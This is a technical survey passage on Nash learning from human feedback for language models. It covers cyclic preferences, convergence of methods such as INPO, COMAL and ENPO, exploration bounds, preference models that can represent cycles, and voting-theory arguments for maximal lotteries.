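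A constant step size gives a faster rate. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) shows that if η is at most β/(β² + ½), each round of this update multiplies the KL distance by at most 1 − ηβ/2. With the largest allowed η, this guarantees a hundredfold reduction within about 470 rounds at β = 0.1 and 46,000 at β = 0.01.

The step size also explains why repeated IPO oscillates. At η = 1/β, the factor π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) disappears and INPO becomes repeated IPO, which fully re-solves IPO against each new policy and oscillates when β is small. A smaller step is equivalent to using the partly refreshed reference policy that Chen and colleagues analyse, with a refresh share of 1 − ηβ.

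### Moving the reference policy

To get from the penalised equilibrium to the original one, a learner can use the first as a new reference policy, solve the penalised game again, and repeat. Let π₁ be the penalised equilibrium around π₀. The calculation that showed multiplicative weights drifting outwards now gives

KL(π* ‖ π₁) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π₀) − KL(π₁ ‖ π₀)

so every move brings the policy closer to the original equilibrium. The formulas differ only in the opponent. Multiplicative weights rewards responses for beating the old policy, while the penalised equilibrium rewards them for beating the new one. In the running example with β = 0.1, the first move from a uniform policy gives 28%, 20% and 52%, and the second gives 18%, 19% and 63%. The distance from equilibrium falls from 0.14 to 0.06 and then to 0.03.

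Two papers from 2024 build on this. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the reference policy a magnet. In each round, the next policy π maximises

average of q_t(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ magnet) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

If η is small enough, every round divides the distance from the penalised equilibrium by at least 1 + ηβ. The magnet then moves to that equilibrium, and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that each new magnet is strictly closer to an equilibrium of the original game, and that the sequence of magnets converges to such an equilibrium.

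COMAL has the same two loops, and its practical version uses INPO for the inner one. The main theorem assumes that the original game has an equilibrium that gives positive probability to exactly the responses the starting model can produce. If the learner solves every penalised game exactly, the KL distance from that equilibrium never increases, and the last policy converges to an equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate for the outer loop.

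The running example satisfies the assumption because its equilibrium uses A, B and C. In a game with a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium uses only that response, so the assumption fails if the starting model can produce any other. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to gibberish, which an equilibrium would presumably never use, so the theorem as stated hardly ever applies to language models. But the assumption may be stronger than necessary. The inequality above only requires that the starting model can produce every response the equilibrium uses, and Wang and colleagues state their result for any starting policy that gives every response some probability.

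Moving the reference policy also solves the problem of the rare answer. At β = 0.01, each move multiplies the odds of that answer by e⁴⁰, so five moves take its probability from 10⁻⁸⁰ to nearly 1. If the preference model was wrong about the answer, those five moves remove the protection that the penalty provided.

### Five algorithms on one cycle

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on a game with three responses, in which b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. At the equilibrium, a, b and c have probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every algorithm started from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and used enough samples in each round to make noise negligible.

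| Algorithm | What its policy did |
|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | jumped between policies that almost always give one response |
| Iterative IPO | cycled |
| SPPO | cycled |
| INPO | converged to the penalised equilibrium |
| COMAL | converged to the original equilibrium |

Iterative IPO is the same as multiplicative weights apart from sampling error. SPPO closely approximates multiplicative weights, but replaces the rescaling constant Z_t with a fixed value. So the first three algorithms failed to converge, and INPO converged to the target it was designed for. A smaller β would have moved that target closer to the original equilibrium, but INPO would have taken more rounds to reach it.

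This is a single, very cyclic game. Its three win probabilities add up to 2.6, and the maximum for judges with consistent rankings is 2. The multiplicative-weights calculation shows that weaker cycles would also push the policy away from the equilibrium, but more slowly, so a short training run might not reveal the problem. The comparison also considers only final policies, and the average of the policies from iterative IPO would do much better than the final one.

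### Stabilising a neural network

Most of these proofs treat each response's probability as a number that the learner can set freely, but changing a neural network's weights alters many probabilities at once. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* analyses such parameterised policies. It first proves that self-play by gradient steps, which is equivalent to Online IPO, converges to the penalised equilibrium if β is large enough. The required β depends on how strongly the policy responds to changes in its parameters.

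To remove that condition, the method adds a second KL penalty, with weight β/s, that keeps each policy close to the result of the previous outer round. Each inner game then has a total KL weight of β(1 + 1/s), which makes it easier to solve. Unlike COMAL, the method keeps the original penalty towards π₀ throughout, so its target remains the penalised equilibrium. If the learner solves the inner games exactly, each outer round divides the KL distance from that equilibrium by at least 1 + s/2. At s = 0.1, the inner games have a KL weight of 11β, and reducing the distance a hundredfold takes at most about 94 outer rounds.

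The guarantee holds for any β up to 1, but only under regularity conditions. These hold for tables of probabilities and for some other well-behaved parameterisations. Nobody knows whether they hold for a language model.

A practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the outer rounds with a slowly moving average of the network's weights. In simulated preference games whose win probabilities varied with context, it came closest to the penalised equilibrium over 25 runs. Online DPO diverged, and Nash-MD, Online IPO and EGPO each moved away from the equilibrium at times.

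### Preference models that can express a cycle

A learner can only find the equilibrium of a cyclic game if the model that judges its responses can represent cycles, which a scalar reward model can't. Munos and colleagues instead train a model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. With enough data, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appeared in training, whereas rewards fitted to a cycle do. The drawback is that comparing 20 responses with one another takes 190 separate predictions.

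The general preference model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, needs only one pass per response. It turns each response y into a vector v(y) and sets

log-odds that y beats y′ = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

where W is a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping the responses flips the sign. In two dimensions, the log-odds are the two vectors' lengths multiplied together and then by the sine of the angle between them. Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each response beats the next about 70% of the time.

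Two dimensions can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it, because the vectors in a cycle surround the origin and a response only beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Huang and colleagues prove this and argue that the problem persists with more dimensions, because some cycle will always prevent a dominant response from fitting. Their proof doesn't fully support that, since it only shows that no dominant response fits when the cycle is placed in all the available dimensions at once. The same cycle also fits into two dimensions, leaving two more for the dominant response, so four are enough for their example. The problem would remain for a cycle whose exact probabilities require every dimension.

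Their own model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds a separate reward:

log-odds that y beats y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

It relies on a theorem that splits any set of log-odds uniquely into a transitive and a cyclic part. Each response's score is its average log-odds against all responses, counting itself as a tie. Differences between scores form the transitive part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. In the running example, the scores are 0.45 for A, −0.60 for B and 0.15 for C:

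| Contest | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |

The cyclic part is one third of the log of 31.5 in all three contests, where 31.5 is the product of the odds around the loop. It would be zero if Bradley-Terry held, because that product would then be 1. Here it accounts for 69% of the sum of the squared log-odds.

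In tests on artificial data with a cycle and a dominant response, the hybrid model learned to identify the dominant response faster than the general preference model and ended up more accurate. The two-dimensional general preference model failed to learn the cycle. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers. The hybrid model scored 57.6% on it with a small base model and 71.0% with a larger one, compared with 55.9% and 70.1% for Bradley-Terry. These gains are weak evidence of cycles in real preferences, since picking a known best answer doesn't require a model to represent cycles, and the hybrid model has extra parameters.

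Huang and colleagues don't report how large the cyclic part is in real preferences. Their trained models wouldn't give a clean estimate, because the vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, whose vectors all have length 1, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the term probably contains some of the transitive ranking. The nearest figure is the 4.2% that Xing found for votes between whole models, much of which could be noise.

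## Exploring a preference game that must be learned

Most convergence results for Nash methods assume that the learner can look up any win probability. A learner that can request only a limited number of comparisons also has to choose which ones to request, and this is harder without a reward function.

In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. Suppose a learner has compared A and C only with B. If it assumed Bradley-Terry preferences, it would calculate the odds of A over C as 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 and predict that A beats C 93% of the time. A actually wins 30% of the time, and no number of further comparisons with B would reveal this. With 1,000 responses, Bradley-Terry preferences have 999 unknowns, which can all be estimated from comparisons with one fixed opponent, whereas a general preference matrix has 499,500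 unknowns.

To confirm that a policy is at equilibrium, the learner doesn't need every entry, only that policy's win rate against each possible opponent. If one of the 1,000 responses beats all the others, the 999 pairs that include it are enough. If three responses form a cycle at the top, the learner needs 2,994 pairs. But the top responses aren't known in advance.

A dataset has unilateral coverage if it contains the equilibrium policy's contests with every opponent. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner can get close to the penalised equilibrium from a fixed dataset of this kind. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) shows that with a KL penalty the error shrinks roughly as 1/n in the number of comparisons n, faster than the earlier 1/√n. But such coverage is unlikely for language models.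 Ye and colleagues note that in one published RLHF run, the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the reference policy exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. A dataset sampled from the reference policy would hardly ever contain such responses, so the learner has to collect comparisons as it learns.

### Optimism that wastes comparisons

In a game, optimism can lead the learner to make comparisons that don't matter, even though it is the obvious way to choose them. Suppose a learner already knows that V beats each of X and Y 60% of the time, but has never compared X with Y. Comparing them would be useless, because V is the best response whichever of the two wins.

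The optimistic rule for dueling bandits described earlier may make it anyway. That rule draws both options from a mixture that would be a best reply to itself if every upper estimate were true. X and Y each have an upper estimate of 1 against the other, so each scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 against an even mixture of the two. V scores only 0.6 against it, so the mixture qualifies. Always playing V also qualifies, but the rule doesn't favour it over the mixture. With 1,000 responses, 498,501 pairs don't include V.

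*Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues, 2021) identified this problem in zero-sum games with several moves. Two optimistic players can both expect to win from the same untried position, although only one of them can. They then cooperate to reach positions that a competent opponent would never allow. In one of the paper's examples, a player chooses between several difficult tasks, and the opponent can cancel all but one of them and force a tie. An optimistic learner may practise every cancellable task, although learning them gains it nothing.

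Loftin and colleagues propose that each player explore the most promising reply to the strongest opposing strategy found so far, rather than to the opponent's exploratory strategy. In the example with V, that strongest strategy is V. Neither X nor Y could plausibly beat it, so the learner doesn't explore how X and Y compare with each other. They prove that the resulting algorithm still finds an equilibrium, and in their tests it needed significantly fewer samples than the original optimistic algorithm.

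### An opponent chosen for its uncertainty

Ye and colleagues' online method also explores on one side only. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a preference model to all the comparisons so far, choosing the likeliest from a fixed class of candidates.
2. Take the penalised equilibrium of that model as the main policy.
3. Choose a second policy, the "enhancer", whose contest with the main policy is the most uncertain.
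4. Collect a batch of comparisons between the two policies' responses.

The main policy is the learner's best guess, with no optimism added, and only the enhancer explores. A contest counts as uncertain if some candidate model matches the fitted model on the comparisons already made but differs from it on this contest.

The proof relies on a limit to how often this can happen. The eluder coefficient, d, bounds the total uncertainty a learner can encounter over a whole run, given that each batch of comparisons reduces what is left. After about 2d rounds, at least one round must have had low uncertainty. In that round the enhancer was the most uncertain opponent available, so the fitted model must have been accurate about every opponent, including the one best able to beat the main policy. No opponent beats the main policy under the fitted model, so none can beat it by much in reality.

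To get within ε of equilibrium with probability 1 − δ, the method needs T ≈ 2d rounds of

18 T log(2TN/δ) / ε²

comparisons each, where N is the number of candidate models. With d = 10, a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 20 rounds of about 3 million comparisons. The bound doesn't depend on β, and it holds whether or not preferences cycle. However, it guarantees only that one of the policies is good. Picking that policy out takes a validation set, and in a game this means finding a strong opponent for every candidate.

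Step 2 assumes an exact solver for penalised games, which self-play can approximate. Step 3 is harder, because nobody has a practical way to find the most uncertain opponent of a neural network. Ye and colleagues instead sample several responses from the main policy (four in their experiments), hold a tournament between them and use the winner as the enhancer's response. This makes the opponent stronger, but no longer selects it for uncertainty. It will also rarely find a response that the main policy almost never gives, since four samples are at most four times as likely to include it as one.

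### Exploring without a bonus

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the enhancer. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, refits the preference model, and adopts that model's penalised equilibrium as its next policy.

XPO collects pairs in the same way, but when preferences are cyclic it does not reach the equilibrium because it fits a single reward to each response. With a general preference model, the comparator distribution affects how fast the learner improves but not what it converges to.

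With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

e^(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ)

where regret adds up each policy's shortfall against its best opponent. For a fixed β, this grows only as log T. Ye and colleagues' result implies growth of about √T, so removing the exploration appears to have improved the guarantee.

The first reason is that the KL penalty limits how far any sensible policy can move. The penalised equilibrium, as before, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(q(y)/β)/Z, where q(y) is y's win rate against it. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so exp(q(y)/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β). Z is an average of the same quantity, so it lies in the same range. Therefore

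e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y)/π₀(y) ≤ e^(1/β)

for every response. The best reply to any policy has the same form, so it obeys the same limits. If a dangerous opponent gives some response with probability p, the reference policy gives it with probability at least p · e^(−1/β). Sampling from the reference policy will therefore turn up every opponent that matters, eventually.

The second reason is that, with a KL penalty, a small error in the estimated win rates shifts the policy only slightly, and a small shift near the optimum hardly changes the payoff. The loss is at most the average squared error divided by β. The squared error after t comparisons is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows as log T. Without the penalty, a tiny error can flip the policy from one response to another. The loss is then proportional to the error, and the total grows as √T.

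So greedy sampling does explore through the reference policy, but the drawback is the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Wu and colleagues' simulations all use β = 1, with six possible responses. In them, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. This fits the theory but doesn't test it where the factor is large.

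Wu and colleagues leave open whether an exponential factor is necessary. A variant of Xie and colleagues' two-response example suggests that it is. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives one response and gives a second, rare response with probability e^(−1/(4β)), which is one in 72 billion at β = 0.01. The rare response always beats the usual one. An opponent that always gives the rare response raises its win rate from 0.5 to 1 and incurs a KL penalty of β · 1/(4β) = 0.25, so the reference policy is at least 0.25 short of equilibrium.

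As in the original example, the learner learns nothing from comparing the usual response with itself. Even without a cycle, if the greedy learner starts with a preference model in which the rare response always loses, it waits about 72 billion rounds for the reference policy to produce that response.

### Replacing the exponential factor

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the factor by assuming more about the preferences and the data. Each response has a known vector of d features, φ(y), and the probability that y beats y′ is

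μ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′) )

where μ is a function such as σ and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix. This has the same form as the general preference model described earlier, except that the features are known in advance.

They prove that a greedy policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the squared error in Θ, divided by β. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, roughly one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Logarithmic regret is therefore not specific to the KL divergence.

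To turn this into a regret bound, the learner draws the opposing response from an exploration policy whose features are spread in every direction. C_min measures the spread in the least covered direction. Leaving out constants, the regret is at most the smaller of

d⁴ (log T)² / (β · C_min) and d² √(T / C_min) · log T

The dependence on 1/β is now linear. When Lee and colleagues apply Wu and colleagues' bound to this model, they get a factor of e^(9/β) instead.

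The result depends heavily on the coverage assumption. If the rare response's features point in a direction that the usual response doesn't cover, the exploration policy must already give the rare response often enough to cover that direction. If its features resemble those of familiar responses, the learner can predict how it will do without seeing it. Lee and colleagues say they assume coverage to set the problem of exploration aside. The first bound is also weak in high dimensions. C_min can't exceed 1/d, so the bound grows at least as fast as d⁵, which is about 10¹⁸ for vectors of length 4,096, a common size inside language models.

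*Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needs no coverage assumption because its algorithm, OMG, collects the missing data itself. OMG estimates the payoffs and solves the penalised game. For each player, it then adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated payoffs, finds the best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and collects data by playing the reply against that strategy. As in Loftin and colleagues' remedy, only the replying player is optimistic.

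Optimistic exploration deals with the rare response at once. An optimistic reply multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its upper estimate divided by β. If the upper estimates are 1 for the rare response and 0.5 for the usual one, the rare response gains a factor of e^(1/(2β)) relative to the usual one, which more than cancels its initial disadvantage of e^(−1/(4β)). At β = 0.01, the optimistic reply gives the rare response nearly every time. Although a passive learner waits longer to see the rare response when β is small, an optimistic learner reacts more strongly to the difference in upper estimates.

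Nayak and colleagues prove that OMG's regret is at most about d²(log T)²/β and also at most about d√T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound is smaller when β is above d/√T. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that threshold is 0.01. The second bound doesn't depend on β, so it still holds as the penalty approaches zero.

The theorem requires payoffs to be linear in d known features of each pair of responses. Any preference matrix meets this condition if every pair has its own feature, but d then grows as the square of the number of responses. For a language model, the guarantee is useful only if a short list of known features predicts every comparison.

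### Moving exploration into the opponent

The methods so far, apart from the tournament shortcut, fit a preference model and then solve a game exactly. INPO avoids both by sampling two responses from its current policy and taking a small step toward the equilibrium. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this sampling can fail. There is a problem on which, if INPO makes n comparisons per round for T rounds and

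4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β))

then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy stays at least a constant distance from equilibrium. At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, INPO can make about 900 million comparisons without getting close. At β = 0.1 the result has almost no force, because e^(2.5) is only about 12.

XPO's answer to the corresponding problem in DPO, lowering the probability of the reference policy's responses, counts as optimism only if a reward function exists. Nan and colleagues therefore put the exploration into the opponent and reverse the sign of XPO's extra term. Round t of their algorithm, ENPO, goes as follows:

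1. Draw t pairs, each with one response from a recent policy and one from an "explorer" policy, and add them to the stored pairs.
2. Draw t fresh responses from the current policy as opponents, and compare every stored response with all of them to estimate its win rate.
3. Fit the next policy to these win rates with a squared loss like INPO's, plus a term that rewards high probability on a second batch of responses from the current policy.
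4. Choose a new explorer.

The extra term in step 3 stabilises the update. Let π_t be the current policy and π the next one. The average of −log π(y) over responses from π_t equals a constant plus KL(π_t ‖ π). So rewarding the learner for keeping its own responses likely is, on average, the same as penalising it for moving away from π_t. Nan and colleagues call this pessimistic.

The explorer resembles Ye and colleagues' enhancer, but it measures disagreement between policies instead of between preference models. For any alternative to the new policy, ENPO takes the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a response. It then looks for an explorer whose responses have a very different average log-ratio from the learner's. The search favours alternatives whose log-ratios differ little within the stored pairs, since the existing data can't rule those out. An alternative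 policy that often gives the rare response would differ sharply from the current one on that response alone. No stored pair includes the rare response yet, so the explorer would choose it.

### What ENPO's guarantee costs

For small β, ENPO's regret is at most proportional to √T/β², ignoring logarithms and a measure of how hard the policy set is to explore. This bound avoids the exponential factor. The theorem requires no reward function or preference model, but it assumes that the policy set is finite and contains the reference policy, the equilibrium, and the exact next step from any policy that isn't already close to equilibrium.

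ENPO's main weakness is the size of its batches. By round t, it has stored t(t + 1) responses, and it compares each of them with t fresh ones. It makes about a million comparisons in round 100 and 26 million over the first 100 rounds. The total grows as T⁴, while the average regret per round shrinks only as 1/√T. Halving the average regret therefore takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many comparisons. In Ye and colleagues' bound, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues didn't try to optimise the batch size, and they suggest that better sampling could reduce it.

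ENPO avoids the difficult computation of solving a game, but choosing the explorer is also difficult because it requires searching over every possible explorer and every alternative policy together. DENPO, the version that Nan and colleagues use to train a language model, approximates this search.

A third algorithm, BENPO, brings back the preference model and the exact game solver in return for a better rate. Its total duality gap over T rounds is at most a constant times

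d · log(TN/δ) / β

with d and N again describing the class of preference models. BENPO is close to Ye and colleagues' method, except that its explorer picks the most uncertain response to each prompt instead of choosing a whole policy. Nan and colleagues credit this finer search with the sharper bound. Unlike OMG, BENPO doesn't need payoffs that are linear in known features.

### Is greedy sampling enough?

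Wu and colleagues' title says that greedy sampling is provably efficient, while Nan and colleagues head one of their sections "Deliberate exploration is necessary". Their theorems don't contradict each other. They cover different algorithms, and the main difference is in how each result depends on β:

| Method | Source of the opposing response | Result, leaving out problem size and constants |
|---|---|---|
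| INPO | current policy | can stay far from equilibrium for about e^(1/(4β)) comparisons |
| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | reference policy | regret at most e^(1/β) · log T |
| Greedy sampling (Lee and colleagues) | exploration policy with assumed coverage | regret at most (log T)²/β |
| Ye and colleagues | most uncertain policy | 1/ε² comparisons, whatever β is |
| OMG | optimistic reply to the equilibrium | regret at most (log T)²/β or √T, whichever is smaller |
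| ENPO | adversarial explorer | regret at most √T/β² |
| BENPO | most uncertain response | regret at most (log T)/β |

Nan and colleagues describe Lee and colleagues' bound as exponential in 1/β, but its current version has the coverage constant C_min instead.

If β is fixed and the number of rounds T grows without limit, greedy sampling does as well as BENPO, with regret of order log T. If T is fixed and β shrinks, the guarantee for greedy sampling soon becomes too weak to be useful, and the case of the rare response shows that actual performance can suffer too. It is therefore fair to call greedy sampling "efficient" at β = 1, but misleading at β = 0.01.

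Small values of β matter here because the penalised equilibrium approaches the von Neumann winner only as β shrinks, and Nan and colleagues train their language models with β at 0.0025 or below. At 0.0025, e^(1/(4β)) is already about 3 × 10⁴³. In the worst case, a learner with no other information about rare responses must explore deliberately.

A cycle alone doesn't create that worst case. In the running example with a uniform reference policy, greedy sampling compares the current policy with each of A, B and C a third of the time, however small β is. The learner therefore soon discovers any response that beats its policy, and the factor e^(1/β) is far too pessimistic. In the hard cases, a response has a tiny reference probability and the learner can't infer its quality from other responses. Language models give many responses tiny probabilities, but many of these are paraphrases of common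 responses, and a preference model can score those paraphrases without having seen them. How much deliberate exploration helps in practice depends on how many good responses are unlike anything the model usually writes, which none of these theorems addresses.

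## Which outcome to want when nothing beats everything

The Nash methods are all designed to find the equilibrium, with or without deliberate exploration. Whether the equilibrium is a good target depends on how one thinks conflicting preferences should be combined, a question voting theorists were studying decades before language models existed.

### The case from voting theory

In voting theory, a lottery is a random choice among candidates. Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 studied the von Neumann winner under the name "maximal lottery". *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should aim for it, and proves that Nash learning without a KL penalty does so. The proof allows for people who are indifferent between two answers, as long as they pick at random when they have to choose.

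The main argument for maximal lotteries is a uniqueness theorem, which Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). They start from two requirements:

- **Population-consistency.** If two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too.
- **Composition-consistency.** Adding new variants of one candidate should not change the probability of any other candidate.

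Maximal lotteries are the only rule, random or deterministic, that meets both requirements. Borda's rule meets the first but fails the second, as the earlier example with extra copies of A and C showed. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and picks that voter's favourite, also fails the second.

Maximal lotteries meet the first requirement because win rates in the combined group are weighted averages of those in the two separate groups. A lottery that wins at least half the time in both groups therefore also does so in the combined group. It is harder to prove that nothing else meets both requirements. The original theorem describes an electorate only by the share of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to the standard setting with a finite number of individual voters.

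Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that maximal lotteries are robust to irrelevant alternatives. This holds for responses that the equilibrium never uses, since removing one doesn't change the equilibrium, but it doesn't hold for responses in a cycle. In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.7. If A and B were the only options, the equilibrium would always give A. When C is added, B gets twice as much weight as A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

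### When the equilibrium is a mixture

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, an equilibrium that always gives one response exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that it is then the only equilibrium. Such an equilibrium requires a Condorcet winner because always giving the same response is an equilibrium only if nothing beats that response, which without ties means it beats every other. When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses.

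Those responses all come from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats everything outside the group. Methods that give weight only to responses in this set are called Smith-consistent. The equilibrium may still give some members of the set no weight. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form an even cycle, and a fourth beats one of them but loses to the other two. The fourth is in the Smith set but gets no weight.

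Liu and colleagues present these mixtures as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a model that mixes its answers doesn't always give the majority's favourite. But the mixing comes from cycles among majorities, and a minority can exist without any cycle. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium always gives that answer and never the one the other 49% prefer.

Smith consistency is also a weaker recommendation than it looks, because many other targets have it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace each win probability t in the game with a payoff Ψ(t). For any Ψ that is continuous at one half, they prove that the game is Smith-consistent exactly when

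Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) whenever t < ½

The log-odds meet this condition. So a game played for log-odds is Smith-consistent too, as is one that counts only who wins the majority, which Shi and colleagues treat separately because its payoff jumps at one half. On the running example, the three games have different equilibria:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 14% | 29% | 57% |
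| Log-odds | 12% | 25% | 64% |
| Majority only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Population-consistency distinguishes them. Under the majority-only payoff, for example, two groups with opposite cycles both choose the even mixture, but may have a Condorcet winner when combined.

Shi and colleagues' condition also matters for trained preference models. The probabilities a model gives for A over B and B over A should add up to 1, but several models in use don't guarantee this, so a policy trained on them may give responses from outside the Smith set. Averaging the model's predictions over both orders would make them add up to 1. Picking out a Condorcet winner requires less of the model, which only has to put each pair on the correct side of one half and rate every response as even with itself.

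They also prove that no smooth payoff can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution, even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For example, a developer who wants each answer's probability to be proportional to exp(reward) can't guarantee that just by switching to another smooth payoff.

### How much satisfaction the equilibrium can cost

A comparison records which answer a user prefers but not how strongly. That missing information matters to a developer who wants users to be satisfied on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger k means more decisive choices. (They write β for k, but this β is unrelated to the KL weight.) A method's distortion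 is the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the highest average utility any policy could reach to the average utility the method reaches.

Their bound for the equilibrium takes four steps:

1. For any two utilities between 0 and 1, the chance that x beats y, minus one half, is at most k(u(x)/4 − ℓ·u(y)), where ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k. This replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight-line bound.
2. Straight lines survive averaging, so the same inequality holds for win rates and average utilities across all users.
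3. The equilibrium wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least zero, so a quarter of the equilibrium's average utility is at least ℓ times the best average utility.
4. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)).

That is about 1.08 at k = 1 and 2.5 at k = 5. If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee anything better. For example, suppose that k = 5 and just under 20% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses A over another response, and the second chooses the other response a little more often than not, so every pair of responses is exactly tied. A has an average utility of about 0.20 and the others about 0.08, but no method can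 identify A from these comparisons, however many there are.

RLHF does worse than the equilibrium in the worst case. Without a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about k when k is large. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in k, because the fitted rewards depend on the comparator distribution. The equilibrium's bound holds for every comparator distribution and every reference policy.

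This is a good argument for the equilibrium if the worst case is the main concern, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium satisfies users better than the Borda winner in a typical population. The argument also assumes that each user is consistent apart from noise, and no population of such users could produce a cycle as strong as the one in the running example.

The bound also doesn't protect subgroups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to every group on a predefined list, even if the groups overlap, by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. The method only works when the developer knows the user's groups.

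### Random answers and odd weights

Pásztor and colleagues object to the equilibrium's randomness because someone who asks the same question twice may not want two different answers. They think randomness is unsuitable where consistency and reliability are critical.

I think the objection is weaker than it first seems. Questions with a clearly correct answer will often have a Condorcet winner, and then the equilibrium isn't random. For matters of taste, a model that serves millions of people can treat the weights as the share of users who get each answer. A developer who wants one fixed answer can calculate how far its win rate against the best reply falls below 50%. In the running example, the shortfall is 10 percentage points for C, the safest fixed answer. In a cycle of 51% majorities, it would be one point.

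The weights can look perverse. In the running example, A is the Borda winner but gets the least weight. Its weight would even fall, from 14% to 12.5%, if A beat B every time instead of 90% of the time. This violates monotonicity, the requirement that an option never lose probability by rising in people's rankings. Kim and colleagues list monotonicity among the properties that maximal lotteries lack.

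The usual reply is that the weights don't measure how good each option is, and that C gains when B weakens because B is the option that beats C. That explains the behaviour, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks extra support for A ought to help A.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* raises a different worry about any target based on average win rates. A response that half the population loves and half hates can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. The paper proposes replacing the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

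### Letting a second policy reply

Pásztor and colleagues propose an alternative, Stackelberg learning, in which the two players move in turn instead of simultaneously. A Leader gives a response, then a Follower sees it and tries to beat it with another. The Leader knows the reply is coming and tries to lose as rarely as possible. Each player can have a KL penalty, and if both penalties are positive, the game has exactly one solution.

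Without penalties, the solution can be worked out backwards. Here is the running example:

| Leader's response | Follower's best reply | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.3 |
| B | A | 0.1 |
| C | B | 0.4 |

The Leader gives C and the Follower replies with B. Randomising never helps the Leader, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying.

The Follower is also useful after training. If a user dislikes the first answer and asks for another, the Follower moves around the cycle from C to B to A, so three answers are enough to reach any user's favourite. Three independent draws from the equilibrium would include A only 37% of the time. But most of this advantage comes from not repeating answers, and drawing from the equilibrium without replacement would also cover all three. The Follower may be more valuable when there are thousands of possible responses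 and only a few are worth trying next.

With four options, though not with three, the Leader's rule can choose a response that loses to every other. Suppose 45% of people rank a fourth response, D, first and the other 55% rank it last, while opinions on A, B and C split evenly into the usual three-way cycle. D loses to each of the others by 55% to 45%, but A, B and C each have a worse defeat, by two to one, so the Leader always gives D. D is outside the Smith set, so the equilibrium never gives it.

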